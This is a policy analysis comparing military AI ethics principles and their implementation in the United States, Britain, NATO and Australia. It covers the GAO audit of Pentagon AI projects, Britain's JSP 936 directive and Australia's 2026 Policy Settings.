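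NATO's requirements are similar, with more emphasis on testing. Robustness usually means that a system keeps working when conditions change, so a good test should include streets as well as sand. The record would include the results of verification and perhaps a certificate. If NATO itself were deploying the classifier, it would also have to assess the risks or impact first, but this commitment does not cover a member state deploying its own. NATO's principles are also less clear about who must act, since most of them describe what "AI applications" will be like and leave the alliance and its members to decide who ensures it.

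The British principles deal with this case most directly. When a system moves to a new context, the UK Ministry of Defence requires a clear definition of responsibility, strict development criteria and fresh attention to possible harms. The commander must understand which environment is right for the classifier. The designated duty holder, the official who answers for the risk, should accept responsibility only if satisfied that he or she can control the system in proportion to the danger, which gives a named person a reason to refuse. The record would state who is responsible and who owns the risks, and would include test results for the city.

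Devitt and colleagues cover the problem under safety. AI should be robust to "distributional shift", meaning that it should remain safe in settings unlike those in its training data. A team using their tools would describe the military context in the checklist, and could add a row to the risk matrix for performance in cities, with a deadline and a person in charge. If the project required a LEAPP, the contractor would have to describe the environments in which the software must work. An investigator could then see whether anyone had thought of cities, and who was supposed to deal with the risk. The report recommends repeated testing and review, but the checklist does not tell a team to start again when the context changes.

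The British principles would therefore be most likely to stop the move, and the Australian tools would produce the most useful record of individual risks. None of the four documents sets a limit on how often the classifier may mistake vans for trucks.

### How scholars compared and judged the lists

Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, found key limitations in the Board's draft and derived five principles of their own:

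- justified and overridable uses
- just and transparent systems and processes
- human moral responsibility
- meaningful human control
- reliable AI systems.

Two of the four authors worked for the British defence ministry's science laboratory, and a third, the Oxford philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, sat on the panel that advised the ministry on its principles.

Taddeo and colleagues argue that principles which ignore a system's purpose are too generic to give guidance. Purpose matters more than design because a force can easily repurpose the same software. They therefore divide military AI into support, such as logistics; adversarial uses without physical force, such as cyber operations; and combat. Support systems must be transparent and respect human autonomy. Cyber operations must also have meaningful human control and safeguards against escalation. Combat systems must meet all these requirements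 and raise further problems, such as telling combatants from civilians.

This is a fair criticism of the three official lists, which apply the same wording to payroll software and missiles. The British ministry partly answers it by requiring teams to apply its policy according to context. But Taddeo and colleagues left combat for a later stage of their research, and their definition of combat includes software that helps identify targets. So their five principles would cover the desert classifier if it were counting trucks in a depot, but not if it were choosing which trucks to attack.

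Stanley-Lockman compared the American principles with the positions of six allies, before the NATO and British lists existed. She found that the allies mostly agreed. They all wanted to comply with existing law, keep humans central and identify ethical risks during design. They differed mainly because some had brought civilian ideas into defence. Her Australian example is contestability, a civilian principle that people should be able to challenge an AI system that significantly affects them. She wrote that the DSTG report recommends applying it to defence, but participants only wanted Defence to consider whether and how people could contest military uses, and to tell the public where it departed from civilian practice.

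In an annex to their 2021 paper, Devitt and Copeland also compare the facets side by side with Australia's civilian principles and those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They find much overlap on responsibility and trust, and gaps on the law of war and the control of weapons. Kate Devitt is the lead author of the DSTG report, so this is not an outside assessment. The comparison is good evidence that civilian principles are not enough for a defence force, but it does not show that the facets are better than a military list, because the annex does not include one.

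The annex also differs from the appendix to the DSTG report. The appendix groups the civilian principle of accountability with traceability, and that of contestability with trust. The annex groups both civilian principles with governance, and gives traceability only an implied civilian equivalent. Because one of the method's developers has sorted the same principles in two ways, a project team cannot rely on the facets to check that it has covered everything, and they work better as prompts for discussion.

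Stanley-Lockman expected the choice between principles and tools to matter less than who oversees them. In 2021 it was too early to tell whether the new ethics committees and AI units would be able to order changes or only recommend them.

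## What was built on the principles, and Australia's adoption of its own

By December 2026 the United States, Britain and NATO had all added procedures or institutions to their principles, and Australia had adopted five principles of its own. Britain had gone furthest in turning principles into duties. The United States had built an extensive toolkit, but its leaders had since prioritised speed, and the office responsible for the tools was understaffed. None of the four appears to have published evidence that its procedures changed how a military AI system behaves.

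### The American strategy and toolkit

Deputy Secretary Hicks's May 2021 memorandum reaffirmed the American principles and set out six "tenets" for applying them. The tenets cover governance, users' trust in the systems, risk management during development and purchasing, the writing of requirements, cooperation with allies and industry, and the workforce. In 2022 the department expanded them into its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which assigns 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", to particular offices.

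*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how the work is divided. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced JAIC in 2022, provides guidance and policy. The armed services and defence agencies carry out their assigned tasks and must find their own staff and money. The department expected this work to speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use software they do not trust.

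The main product for project teams was the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a collection of online resources in which the department undertakes to turn its ethical principles into "concrete benchmarks for each use case". *The DoDs Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a webinar from CSIAC, one of the department's information centres, gives examples of the tools. Data cards and model cards record where data came from and what a model cannot do. Teams can also use lists of common failures and algorithmic impact assessments, while dashboards show senior officials who is complying. By 2024 the department offered its teams more tools than the DSTG report did.

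### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of using models that do not reliably do what people intend.

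The strategy's section on "Responsible AI" is a single paragraph subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth rules out models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and 180 days, until early July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The section does not discuss human responsibility, testing or the ability to switch a system off.

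Commercial AI companies usually forbid some uses of their models. Suppose a company's terms barred customers from using its model to select targets without human approval, but the law allowed this use. Under the new language, the company would have to give up either the restriction or the contract. The clause does not permit anything unlawful, but it leaves any restraint beyond the law to the department. The draft LEAPP took almost the opposite approach, asking suppliers to explain the ethical frameworks behind their designs.

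It therefore matters more whether the department's 2020 principles are still in force, and they appear to be. Hegseth neither mentions nor revokes them, and in October 2026 GAO still defined Responsible AI as the approach that implements them. But he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his strategy. The principles are not statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive procedures that rest on them. There is already some tension over testing. The "reliable" principle requires it throughout a system's life, but Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas where he wants "blockers" removed.

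### How far American projects followed the guidance

The GAO review is the best public evidence on whether American teams follow the guidance. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a website's summary of the review, lists the ten as the five armed services, three agencies that deal with intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

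According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), all ten respondents had taken at least one step towards the governance tenet, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any.

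Four respondents answered that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. This is probably the most worrying result, because engineers build to requirements and testers test against them. A principle left out of the requirements depends on the team's goodwill. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that some projects were at an early stage. She also said that the tenets come from a memorandum and are not a formal department instruction, though people who build AI for the Pentagon understand them to be important.

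Ten projects are a small sample. CDAO officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, and that they thought the true number was probably higher. EconoTimes notes GAO's warning that the sample cannot show how common the problems are. Officials were also describing their own projects, and their answers covered only the steps taken, so even perfect scores would not have shown that the systems were safe. The survey ran from June to August 2025, months before Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused the gaps that the survey found.

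Some of the gaps had practical causes. In Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. The second complaint resembles the worry about foreign proprietary systems at the Canberra workshop, although here the customer was the US Air Force.

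The central office was also weak. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026, and officials doubted they would fill the rest during a restructuring. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services are supposed to share what they have learned, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that staff had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four of the surveyed organisations said that collaboration would have helped with problems they met during the gap. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 lines of effort.

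GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter, with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and address the staff shortage. The department agreed by email. GAO confirmed to NPR that the department had done neither as of 22 October, though that was only eight days after publication, too soon to prove neglect. The department's response to an earlier request is less encouraging. GAO had asked it to define and identify its AI workforce and to set a timeline for doing so. The department partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but a year later it had provided nothing further. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to act on such earlier recommendations.

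In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's programmes continue and that the new term does not change existing regulations. But the office's redesigned website names only its head and his deputy, while earlier versions listed more officials. Pentagon spokespeople also declined to confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and control. Someone inside the department may well be clearly responsible for Maven, but the public can no longer check who.

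### Britain's directive and its senior officers

The UK Ministry of Defence issued *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* in November 2024 as a directive for all its staff. It keeps the five principles of 2022 and attaches duties to each, many of them worded with "must". It covers target recognition, autonomous vehicles and personnel software, but not low-risk uses of ordinary office tools. A team that cannot comply with a requirement may adapt it if the team assesses and manages the extra risk.

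Every project must begin with an ethical risk assessment and repeat it when a material change alters the risk. The team rates the likelihood and impact of harm, and the rating determines who must approve the project, up to ministers in the most serious cases. The rating uses "residual" risk, which is the risk that remains if the planned safeguards work. A team that overestimates its safeguards could therefore send a dangerous project to an official who is too junior. The ministry partly guards against this by giving special attention to novel or contentious uses and to AI in "kinetic effects", such as strikes.

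Other duties extend the 2022 list:

- Teams must identify each group that a system affects and assess the effects on it.
- They must define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work, and show that it meets its performance targets there with a level of confidence that suits the risk.
- When the context of use changes, they must re-examine how people control the system.
- If a system poses unacceptable ethical risks, they must halt its development or use safely until they can manage those risks.

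These rules would make it much harder to use the desert classifier in a city without new tests. The last rule also partly fills a gap in the British principles by requiring someone to take a system out of use if it behaves in unintended ways, though it does not require designers to build in an off switch.

The ministry is more modest about explanation. It accepts that nobody may be able to explain how a neural network reached an individual decision, and relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk. This is realistic, but an investigator who asks why the classifier flagged a particular van may get no answer.

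Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the ministry's second most senior civil servant an annual statement of ethical assurance based on auditable evidence. When an AI system passes from developers to users, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. The requirement for teams to assess ethical risk is public, but the guidance on how to do it is in Part 2 of the directive. *Supporting Resources*, a page linked to Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory, describes Part 2 as not available to the public.

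The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have nominated one of these officers, from the Army to Sheffield Forgemasters, a state-owned steelmaker, and summarises their first annual statements. It describes the work as at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training, and a few were not yet using AI. All the statements listed the shortage of qualified and experienced staff as the biggest challenge. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and the ministry acknowledged that turning high-level policy into instructions for particular uses was unfinished.

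The report shows that the ministry had set up a chain of responsibility, but is less useful as evidence that the duties work. The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but does not publish the statements behind this judgement. It gives no figures for projects assessed, referred to ministers or halted, so a British reader in 2025 could not tell whether anyone in the chain had ever stopped a project. The senior officers make sure that their organisation has suitable processes, but do not test or certify systems or take direct responsibility for deploying them. The ethics advisory panel, which had met ten times by then, provides some outside scrutiny.

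### NATO's review board and the missing certificate

NATO's defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 as a forum for members to work out how to apply the six principles. Its first task was to write a certification standard by the end of 2023, which developers were to use to check new AI and data projects against the principles. The standard would have given the alliance something closer to a method.

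In July 2024 NATO revised its AI strategy. It kept the principles, paid more attention to generative AI, and planned an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI, drawing on existing test centres. The certification standard was by then overdue. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence, which supports the board's work, wrote in JSP 936 that the board "is developing" it. Two years later, no finished version appears to be public. NATO's reliability principle mentions certification, so a supplier would still lack the obvious way to prove compliance.

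### Australia's Policy Settings

The federal government's policy on responsible AI took effect in September 2024 but exempted the defence portfolio, according to The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026). Defence set up an AI Centre late that year, and iTnews' *Defence's AI Centre hunts value in 1 billion unstructured documents* reported that it had a dozen full-time staff some months later. In March 2026 the department published its Policy Settings, which apply to the Australian Defence Force, the department and the Australian Submarine Agency. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, follows its own ethical framework.

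The Australian Department of Defence sets three obligations. The first is lawfulness, which requires staff to seek legal advice as early as possible on whether AI in a weapon needs an Article 36 review. The Conversation calls the commitment to these reviews a notable difference from allied policies, though Australia was already carrying them out. The second obligation is to follow five principles, and the third is to apply controls, including testing, training and reviews after incidents, in proportion to the risk.

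The five principles closely match the British ones:

| Australia, 2026 | United Kingdom, 2022 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable | Responsibility | Australia requires "informed judgement and care", much as the American and NATO lists do; Britain requires defined means of human control |
| Human-centric | Human-centricity | Both cover effects on people, but only Britain mentions the targets of military action |
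| Explainable | Understanding | Australia requires traceable links between inputs and outputs; Britain requires that the relevant people understand the system |
| Reliable and secure | Reliability | Australia adds "well-defined use cases", a phrase also in NATO's list |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation | Australia limits the duty to what designers can reasonably anticipate; Britain extends it to systems that learn or move to a new use |

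The resemblance does not prove that Australia copied the British list. The department says its principles were informed by the government-wide policy and Australia's civilian AI ethics framework, and that the Policy Settings implement three international declarations on military AI. It does not cite British, American or NATO principles. The Conversation writes that the policy "draws on those of its closest allies", but it only describes the allied policies and does not show how Australian officials used them.

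The Australian wording on explanation may be the hardest to apply. Britain accepts that some of a neural network's decisions cannot be explained, while Australia says the relationship between inputs and outputs "must be traceable". The department can achieve this if it only means keeping good logs, but many modern systems would fail if it means that someone can follow the network's reasoning. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* approves of the risk-based approach but raises a similar doubt about how the traceability and accountability duties will work in electronic warfare.

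The most concrete part of the policy is the Accountable Officer, the one identifiable official who is accountable for the actions, decisions and outcomes of each AI capability at its current stage of life. The officer may delegate tasks but stays accountable, must document and accept the system's risks and limits, and chooses how people will control it, for instance by approving each action or by supervising. When the capability passes to another official, the two must document the transfer. Everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution. Gaetjens and colleagues recommended an accountability framework in 2022, and these rules at least begin to provide one.

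The department's list of related documents includes the civilian AI ethics principles of 2019 but not the DSTG report. The department also does not mention the five facets, the checklist, the risk matrix or the LEAPP. Its policy does require a named person for each system, early legal advice, written records and more control where the risk is higher, all of which Devitt and colleagues had wanted. These ideas are common in military AI policies, so their presence does not show that the workshop influenced this one. Two of the workshop's more distinctive topics, sovereign capability and de-escalation, do not appear in the policy.

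The policy could also fill the blank that the draft LEAPP left for an official ethical framework. But it shares one of the draft's weaknesses. It tells officials to match controls to risk but, unlike JSP 936, does not give a scale of risk or state who must approve a dangerous project. Australia now has the principles it declined to write in 2021, although it has not officially adopted the forms meant to help teams apply such principles.

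The Defence AI Centre is to develop ways of monitoring compliance, and parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General can examine Defence's use of AI as they examine its other work. The policy was nine months old in December 2026, too early to expect results. An article in The Conversation said it gave little detail on implementation, monitoring and resources, and was closer to a statement of intent than the British and American policies. A writer for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, called it "the right policy" but noted that the doctrine for applying it was still under review. The writer gives the example of a soldier who has seconds to authorise an attack recommended by a coalition partner's AI. The Policy Settings make that soldier accountable for the decision, but do not state how much checking would count as "informed judgement and care" in the time available.
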